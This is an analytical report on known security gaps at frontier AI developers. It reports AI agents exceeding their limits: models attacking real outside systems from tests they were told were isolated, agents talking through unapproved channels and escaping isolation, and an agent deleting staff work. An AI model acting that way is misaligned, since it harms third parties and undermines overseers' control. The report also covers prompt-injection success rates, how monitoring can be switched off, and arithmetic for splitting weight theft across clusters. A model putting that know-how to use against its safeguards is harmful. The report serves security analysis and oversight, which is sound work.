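The experiments most closely match GAO's findings on contracts that left security out. Programmers, like weapon contractors, mostly delivered what the customer asked for. The freelancers who used Base64 show why "be cyber resilient" is a poor requirement, since someone can sincerely but wrongly believe they have met it. A request for a named method, with a test that the customer runs before paying, would be harder to misunderstand.

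The experiments are less informative about known gaps because the researchers didn't point out a flaw to see whether anyone would ship it anyway. Some programmers forgot about security, and others had never learned how to store a password properly. The researchers also didn't vary the deadline, so these experiments can't test schedule pressure.

The surveys and audits differ on deadlines. Between 27% and 54% of respondents in the 2020, 2025 and 2026 surveys gave a deadline as a reason, but none of the officials' explanations in GAO's 2018 audit was a delivery date. People may be more willing to admit to rushing in an anonymous survey than to a government auditor. Software companies may also be in more of a hurry than weapon programmes, which take years. It would help to know how many respondents thought of deadlines before seeing a list of reasons, because people readily agree with an explanation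 that makes someone else responsible for the decision.

The scanner records support the auditors' finding that organisations leave known flaws open for long periods, and they cover thousands of organisations instead of nine programme offices or five sites. But they don't show whether a computer is unpatched because its team is overworked, because a manager accepted the risk, or because everyone has forgotten it exists. Some of the unpatched computers may also be disconnected from every network, which would make their flaws hard for an attacker to reach.

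## How well frontier AI developers protect their model weights

Scanner records don't show whether anyone chose to leave a flaw open. The companies that train the most capable AI models publish little about individual flaws, but several have published which attackers they are trying to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed the most. In August 2026 it acknowledged that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its model weights against the most dangerous insiders or against states using new methods of attack.

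AI companies are preparing for state espionage. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Any shortfall in their defenses against these spies is therefore a known gap.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's protections to its capabilities. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

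In October 2024, Anthropic listed the security controls it planned for ASL-3, some of which it already had (Anthropic, 2026). The list included ending permanent, high-privilege access to the weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed the extra protection, but wanted to test and improve the controls before they became necessary. This is a rare public example of a company strengthening its security without a known theft to prompt it. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to approve any access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. In its full report on the standard, Anthropic said it might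 change these measures, or remove them if a model turned out not to need them.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, copying them should take a long time and attract attention. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over an unrestricted line carrying 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the copy would take nearly 12 days. About 5,000 people could still receive text at once under that limit, at 50 tokens a second each and four bytes per token.

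The limit is weaker if the company has many copies of the model. With 200 clusters, each under the same limit, a thief who controlled them all could take a different part from each and finish in under an hour and a half, so somebody has to monitor the total across all sites. The limit also doesn't stop a person from carrying out a disk. In May 2025 Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and said it expected to lower the permitted rates over time.

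### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard no longer covered the insiders best placed to steal the weights, though it still covered insiders without such access.

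The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. On weapons, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards on many different requests, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It also reasoned that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model.

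The argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but one insider who posts them online can give everyone a copy without safeguards. Jailbreaks may well be more common than thefts, but a company can block a jailbreak after discovering it and can't recall published weights.

The date of the change suggests that Anthropic may have altered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time for the release. The change may also be innocent, since a company about to apply a standard has good reason to read it closely and correct it. No public document shows anyone at Anthropic weighing the launch date against protection from insiders, so the timing is weak evidence of schedule pressure.

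### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The old version committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The security parts of the July 2026 text are as follows.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
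|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types of such weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

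For the two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic therefore recommends a level of security it doesn't promise to reach. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide steps on its own. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which every precaution slows a team down.

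The argument is only partly right about theft. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27%. That chance falls to about 20% if one company cuts its own risk to 1%, and to about 3% if all three do. One company acting alone reduces the danger, but by much less than all three together. If a thief attacks whichever company is weakest, one company's effort may achieve nothing. These invented figures illustrate why Anthropic prefers a common rule. Common deadlines helped in a similar way with train radios and payment cards.

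Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If some competitors are close behind and careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most, the policy permits a delay but doesn't require one.

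Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its systems might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. But its target date for a broad strengthening of internal security is 1 July 2027, when it aims to have completed "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic doesn't say that completing the whole list would amount to SL4. If the early forecast is right, a model that calls for SL4 by Anthropic's own reasoning could be in use months before this work is due.

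### The August 2026 Risk Report

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The second came out on 14 August 2026. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says that ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws in a new attack. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of stopping those insiders and states.

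Anthropic named the attackers it did not expect to stop, whereas the officers who overlooked insurgents when thinking about Predator video had underestimated an attacker. Anthropic's decision is closer to formal risk acceptance. Under its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. A federal authorising official has a similar role, but doesn't work for a company that earns money from the system.

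Anthropic lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys, separate network zones, and a requirement that users of the most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. The company blacked out caveats to six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six. The redactions hide details that an attacker could use, but without them outsiders can't judge whether a control covers every machine or only some. Incomplete coverage was a problem at the missile-defence sites, where some rules did not reach every account. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the unredacted report, so some people inside the company can check the claims.

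Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect, for several reasons:

- It is adding computers from several providers, some of which have better security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use the models too.
- Stricter checks on customers make it harder to misuse a model through normal access, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

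When American shops adopted chip cards, closing one route to fraud pushed criminals towards another, so the point about customers is plausible. For the same reason, better safeguards on a product can increase the need to secure the weights.

The harm from stolen weights depends partly on what attackers can already get for free. The blog's author thinks GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, is as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If so, a criminal would gain little by stealing Mythos 5 for cyberattacks. But this is one person's opinion, and a stolen model could still be better in other fields or help a rival developer catch up.

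The same report discloses that contractors misused access to Anthropic's models, though nobody took any weights (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

### The dispute over cloud providers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard should stop. Anthropic's models run partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. While that version was in force, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's security commitment. He reasoned that, with approval from a senior executive at one of these companies, corporate spies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.

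Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 everywhere its models ran, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

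Both of Clinton's answers can be true, because Anthropic may use the same controls in rented data centres as elsewhere without promising that those controls would stop the data centres' owners. But the lack of that promise makes the first answer much less reassuring to anyone worried about the owners.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover the threat. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and pointed to a similar definition published by CISA. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their own partners. He also said that at the current level of capability he was mainly concerned about terrorists, and that blocking most opportunistic thieves would be enough to contain that danger.

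The policy's wording favours Habryka. It did not define "insider", but its list of attackers in scope referred to "internal employees". It named corporate espionage and made no exception for business partners. It also required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would make little sense if everyone with access there were automatically excluded. Karnofsky said he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights themselves, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people under that broader wording, instead of the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

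Anthropic's best defence in the text is its promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which a company can meet without stopping every attacker on the list. But if three of the best-equipped companies in the world fall outside "most attackers", a reader would expect Anthropic to say so in the policy.

A cloud provider's executives are unlikely to order the theft of model weights. Doing so would probably be a serious crime, and a provider that was caught could lose far more than it gained. Even Habryka put the chance at about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile in the following year. A more likely danger is a provider's employee who secretly works for a foreign state. The policy excluded that attacker on either reading, because it also left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic by compromising insiders.

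Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This could reduce how much a developer has to trust its providers. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several such systems, so the technique doesn't fully remove the need for that trust.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Version 3 dropped the detailed lists of attackers, but the August Risk Report still includes corporate espionage in the scope of ASL-3 and excludes sophisticated insiders. The ambiguity may matter less as Anthropic builds its own data centres. In October 2026 it added goals for their physical security, a job its landlords had previously done.

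### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. At SL3, a company can probably keep out organised criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports the same finding.

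Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, went slightly further, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

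Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can't see how well a company separates its networks or how quickly it notices an intruder, and might rate it too low or too high. The assessments are not public, so the reported rating depends on anonymous descriptions of them in the newspaper's account, which Reuters could not verify.

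But part of the conclusion follows from Anthropic's own statements. SL3 should also stop insiders, but since May 2025 Anthropic has excluded the most dangerous insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. A reader could conclude from the policy alone that the company did not promise full SL3 protection. Its actual defences may be better than it promised, since two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would also hinder an insider. There is hardly any disagreement about state attackers, because Anthropic had already said in August that it did not meet the standard for stopping them.

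There is less evidence on OpenAI because the company has not published a comparable statement about which attackers its defences don't cover. The rating is based mainly on the anonymous sources and Rosen.

The report came out the same week the US government disclosed that AI companies had found ways to weaken some of the encryption that protects banks and communications. Anyone who stole the models behind such discoveries might be able to repeat them. This gives foreign intelligence services a stronger reason to attempt a theft, but it doesn't change how well the companies can defend against one.

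### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security controls for models with "High" capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattack. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt its development until it had specified adequate controls. The framework lists types of control but doesn't use RAND's levels. In 2024, OpenAI described some of the measures protecting its research computers, which resemble Anthropic's and include approval by more than one person and limits on outgoing traffic.

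OpenAI has had at least one serious intrusion. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal employee forum and stole details about the design of new technology discussed there. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, since no customer data had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

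The intrusion prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, to send the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak. He said the dismissal was partly about the memo, which OpenAI denied. Aschenbrenner had therefore warned the board by 2023 or early 2024, but this does not establish that his assessment of the defences was correct.

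CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). A small team with an ordinary commercial AI model is a much weaker attacker than a state. However, access to one of a company's systems does not necessarily give access to its weights, which should have further protection.

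Google DeepMind has made the clearest use of RAND's scale. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Like Anthropic, it presented these as levels for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves less if others don't match it. DeepMind did not say which level it had reached. Google owns most of the data centres it uses, so it has less need to trust another company with its weights.

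Meta and xAI have published shorter commitments. Meta's 2025 framework calls for protection against theft of its most dangerous models where this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The word "commercially" openly allows cost to limit protection, which the other companies' documents do less directly. In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. This is roughly the same scope as ASL-3, but xAI gave much less detail to support its claim.

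Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so nobody needs to steal those. Security still matters for the weights they keep private, including those of some of Alibaba's largest models. These companies have disclosed much less than Anthropic about how they protect private weights.

Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft. This makes their security easier to compare, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply by accurately describing weak protection.

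### Gaps that money or time could close

Rosen proposes well-known security measures: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly, and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long used isolated networks, so the main obstacle is the loss of speed and convenience. Isolation doesn't guarantee safety, as the Inspector General found when visiting missile-defence sites, but it does force an attacker to find another way in.

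Anthropic's roadmap contains the best public evidence on whether an AI company could work this way. In spring 2026, the company began a "moonshot" project to test extreme security practices. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It also said that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

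By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under these conditions. It said it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun introducing the necessary controls. This progress suggests that at least part of the work is easier than Anthropic thought in May. Serving a finished model is also easier to isolate than research, because researchers constantly bring in new software and data. The prototypes left some things untested because Anthropic gave physical security a lower priority.

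The delay in May shows that a staff shortage was holding back some of the work. Anthropic postponed the improvements because it could not do both projects at once. More money might have helped, though people who understand both security and AI research are scarce. GAO's audit found a similar shortage of people who understood both security and weapons.

A company can't close other gaps without outside help. It depends on cloud providers to guard their buildings and on chip makers to supply hardware without hidden weaknesses. Rosen wants the US government to share classified assessments of foreign hackers, which a private company can't obtain by itself. Data centres already under construction may be a harder problem. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets"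 because nobody could refit them to the necessary standard. If Harris is right, each year of building below that standard adds more sites that later protection has to work around.

The clearest case of a gap that nobody can yet close is the inability to stop the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and Anthropic's statement that no developer can stop novel state attacks suggests this had not changed by August 2026. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what the top levels would require, but SL4 is a lower standard than SL5, so the inability to reach SL5 doesn't explain why a company remains at SL3.

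No frontier developer appears to have published a price or a date for reaching SL4 or SL5. Lost research productivity may cost more than the security measures themselves. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on research and computing, and a secure network costs another $500 million a year. If isolation makes its research 10% less productive, the company loses $2 billion worth of work a year, four times the cost of the network. The two costs would be equal if productivity fell by 2.5%. Anthropic built its prototypes largely to measure this loss, but its roadmap does not include the result.

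## Security gaps in released AI products and internal systems

A company may never learn whether anyone has stolen its model weights. Weaknesses in released AI products are easier to study, because outsiders can test the products and developers publish some of their test results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also described security failures inside their organisations. The companies knew about some of these gaps when they released the affected products, while others stayed open for months because nobody in charge had noticed them.

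### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a model that takes actions for its user, such as answering email or filling in web forms. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents, because an instruction hidden on a web page could lead to a payment or a deleted file. It is also hard to prevent, because the user's request and the contents of the page both reach the model as text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Training makes the model better at this but can't guarantee that it will ignore every injected instruction.

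In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, without having solved prompt injection. The next day its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, publicly called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Two months later OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams against people.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published how often such attacks worked in their own tests:

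| Agent | Test | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios | 62% | 23% |
| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts per scenario | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The attacker in the last row's test could keep trying, so that row does not mean that agents became less safe. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, at least one in 200 would almost always have worked. The measured rate was lower, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. No attack worked in a separate coding test.

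Anthropic widened access to its browser agent as the measured risk fell. It gave the August 2025 version to only 1,000 customers. In November, it reported that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model with better safeguards, and it opened the agent to more customers while warning that 1% was still a meaningful risk. In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model about as vulnerable to attacks on agents as two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. This may be because progress had slowed or because the rates were already low.

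These releases come close to formal risk acceptance, because the companies named the weakness, measured it and added compensating controls. Atlas users can let the agent browse without access to their accounts, and Claude for Chrome asks for approval before risky actions such as purchases. But a user who accepts the risk to their mailbox also accepts it on behalf of everyone who has emailed them.

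The usual explanations fit prompt injection poorly, because no complete fix exists that a deadline or budget could have blocked. The companies could only restrict the agents further or withhold them. They are unlikely to have misjudged attackers, since Stuckey predicted that attackers would spend significant time and resources on prompt injection. Schedule pressure is plausible, because the start-up Perplexity had released a rival browser three months before Atlas, but neither company has published evidence that anyone weighed a launch date against the risk.

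Some other weaknesses already have remedies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that some developers lacked misuse defences that their peers already used.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to email, databases and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic's MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* describes MCP as the industry standard. The security firm OX Security reported that a design choice in MCP could let attackers run any command on as many as 200,000 servers. In 2026, Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was expected.

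The dispute is about how an AI application starts a tool on its own machine. The application reads a command from its settings and runs it, which launches a small program that connects the model to the tool. This is safe if the machine's owner wrote the settings. But if a product lets strangers change them, for example through a web form, they can make the machine run a different command.

Anthropic's answer has some merit, since any software that launches other programs has this power, and a developer who accepts settings from strangers ought to check them. The case for changing MCP is that many developers will forget to check, and a safer default in the shared code would protect them all. OX Security sells security products, and its figure is an estimate of how many servers are exposed, not how many were broken into.

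A stricter design would break some existing tools. If applications ran only commands on an approved list, any tool that starts with a different command would stop working. The list would also need to include general-purpose programs such as Python, which many tools use and which can run almost any code. Applications could instead require a signed description of each tool, but every toolmaker would have to supply one. Until they did, applications would have to either reject tools without a signed description or run them unverified, much like the railways' choice between rejecting old equipment and accepting insecure messages. Asking the user to approve each command would break fewer tools, but it wouldn't help on a server that nobody is watching.

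Anthropic's reply best supports divided responsibility as the cause, because it leaves the checking to each application's developers. Microsoft's security centre similarly told Andrew Harris that an attacker would first need control of the customer's server. Responsibility for MCP became more divided in December 2025, when Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation that it shares with other companies. Concern about compatibility may also have discouraged a change, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic had a repair ready and rejected it for that reason.

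### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, in use since May 2025, include filters that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. But until April 2026, these filters did not run on the conversations of contractors whom outside firms had hired to rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

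The contractors' conversations carried a software flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the conversations that the filters should have caught. Anthropic left vetting contractors to the outside firms, and it acknowledges that many of them had no screening that would have stopped someone trying to make a weapon.

This was a failure of control because Anthropic had a rule and a working filter but failed to check that the filter ran everywhere the rule applied. For it to have been an accepted risk, someone with authority would have had to know that the filters were off for these contractors and decide that the benefit was worth the danger. But Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms at all when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, with the gap still open.

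The public account leaves open the possibility that someone at Anthropic knew. Whoever created the flag knew what it did, but may not have known whose conversations would carry it. Contractors who asked dangerous questions as part of their work may also have noticed that nothing blocked their questions and assumed this was deliberate.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This supports Anthropic's view that the gap very probably did no harm, but reading flagged conversations can't reveal misuse that Sonnet 5 missed.

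Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes another case from the company's August report. Filters meant to keep certain experimental transcripts out of the training data had been set up wrongly for several generations of models, partly because teams had misunderstood one another.

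Divided responsibility is the best-supported cause of the missing biological filters, because outside firms chose the people and Anthropic ran the safeguards. The published accounts contain no sign that a deadline or the cost of a repair kept the gap open. There was a mistaken belief about Anthropic's own defences, not about its attackers.

### The contractors' key

In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological filters.

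Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the gap had lasted because the company was unaware of it. No published evidence shows that anyone there had known about the flaw and accepted it. Tom's Hardware describes what may be the same case, in which a contractor's employee got into Mythos and then let colleagues use it.

Anthropic thinks the risk from this access was low and reviewed the logs to check. thezvi agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries more that someone used the model's answers to train a competing model.

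### Known gaps in internal monitoring

Anthropic knows it doesn't monitor all of its AI agents. It uses other models to review what the agents do, but for some kinds of work it checks only a sample, such as 25% or 5%. According to thezvi, Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off.

In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent could start other agents that acted without asking permission. It deleted other people's work, apparently by accident, and staff noticed and shut it down. When Anthropic published its report, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of these computers, though the company said it was extending the coverage.

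Unlike the missing filters, these fully meet the definition of known gaps. Cost is a likely reason for checking samples instead of everything, but the published account includes neither the price of a full check nor the name of anyone who approved the remaining risk.

### Test environments connected to the internet

To test whether a model can break into computers, developers have it attack an imitation network. They turn off some safeguards to see what the model can do, so they rely on the test environment to keep it away from real systems. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that this protection had failed.

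Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Fortune (2026) attributed the mistake to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would take responsibility for the repairs.

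OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test that should have been isolated. One supplier's mistake had therefore exposed at least two developers.

Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly. Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident from January 2026, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

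Divided responsibility is again the best-supported explanation, because each company could assume that the other had checked the connection. But important facts are missing. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of the danger. He also asked again whether anyone had noticed strange network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. If someone had reported such traffic, the open connection would count as a known gap.

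In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. It later put more blame on the behaviour, but still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

The UK government's AI Security Institute took a similar risk deliberately when it connected a test to the internet so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what the institute had intended. The institute thinks this was partly because it had not told them how they could use the connection. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the problem within about an hour. This was closer to risk acceptance, and the institute had a reason to watch because it knew the connection was open.

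### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Some of the software flaws involved were previously unknown, but OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent communicating with others through an unapproved channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance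 of what the other team had seen in May. The break-in at Hugging Face began a few days after the outage, and OpenAI started to shut down the tests on 19 July.

Some employees therefore knew that the isolation had failed, but the people deciding whether to continue did not have all the facts. The gap was known but nobody had properly accepted it, and divided responsibility explains this well. OpenAI has not said whether the staff on duty in June were also trying to keep the tests on schedule.

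OpenAI and Anthropic probably also underestimated the danger from their own models. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards and monitoring from its released products to these tests, and Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

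OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can restart it. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This changes the default from June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment. It now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, and use monitoring that can end a test. For its own tests, it built a system that blocks suspicious actions before they run and alerts a person.

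### Releases that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Developers have sometimes delayed a wider release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, described the model as the company's most capable so far. But Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and non-profit organisations, reportedly because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. Through this programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web.

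Anthropic made this decision without waiting for a public attack, whereas Microsoft halted work on Windows in 2002 only after two worms had spread. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic worried mainly about what customers might do with Mythos, not about a flaw that would expose those customers. It later offered the public Claude Fable 5, with filters against cyberattacks, and reserved Mythos 5, without those filters, for selected partners. The contractors' key shows that such a restriction also depends on controlling internal access to the model.

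In the same month, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It paused most new features, and each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The overlooked evaluations included tests in which its models were already reaching real systems.

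After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed Astra, its next major model, and paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold in late August. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's training pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic itself describes a narrower pause, covering the higher-risk training environments.

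OpenAI cited the incident and Astra's expected abilities as its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It thought models of Astra's class might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack, at which its own framework calls for a halt. OpenAI may therefore have delayed partly to follow an existing rule. It had released Astra models to the public by November 2026, so customers waited a few months at most.

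These pauses show that companies do not always give in to schedule pressure, but they don't show how strong the pressure was. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, and neither company has said how much revenue it gave up or how much it considered its rivals' release dates.

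## What the record predicts for frontier AI developers

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed another escape by its AI agents and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. If the causes of older security gaps also operate at AI companies, those causes should help predict where the next failures will occur. Each prediction needs a stated result that would count against it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* similarly ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

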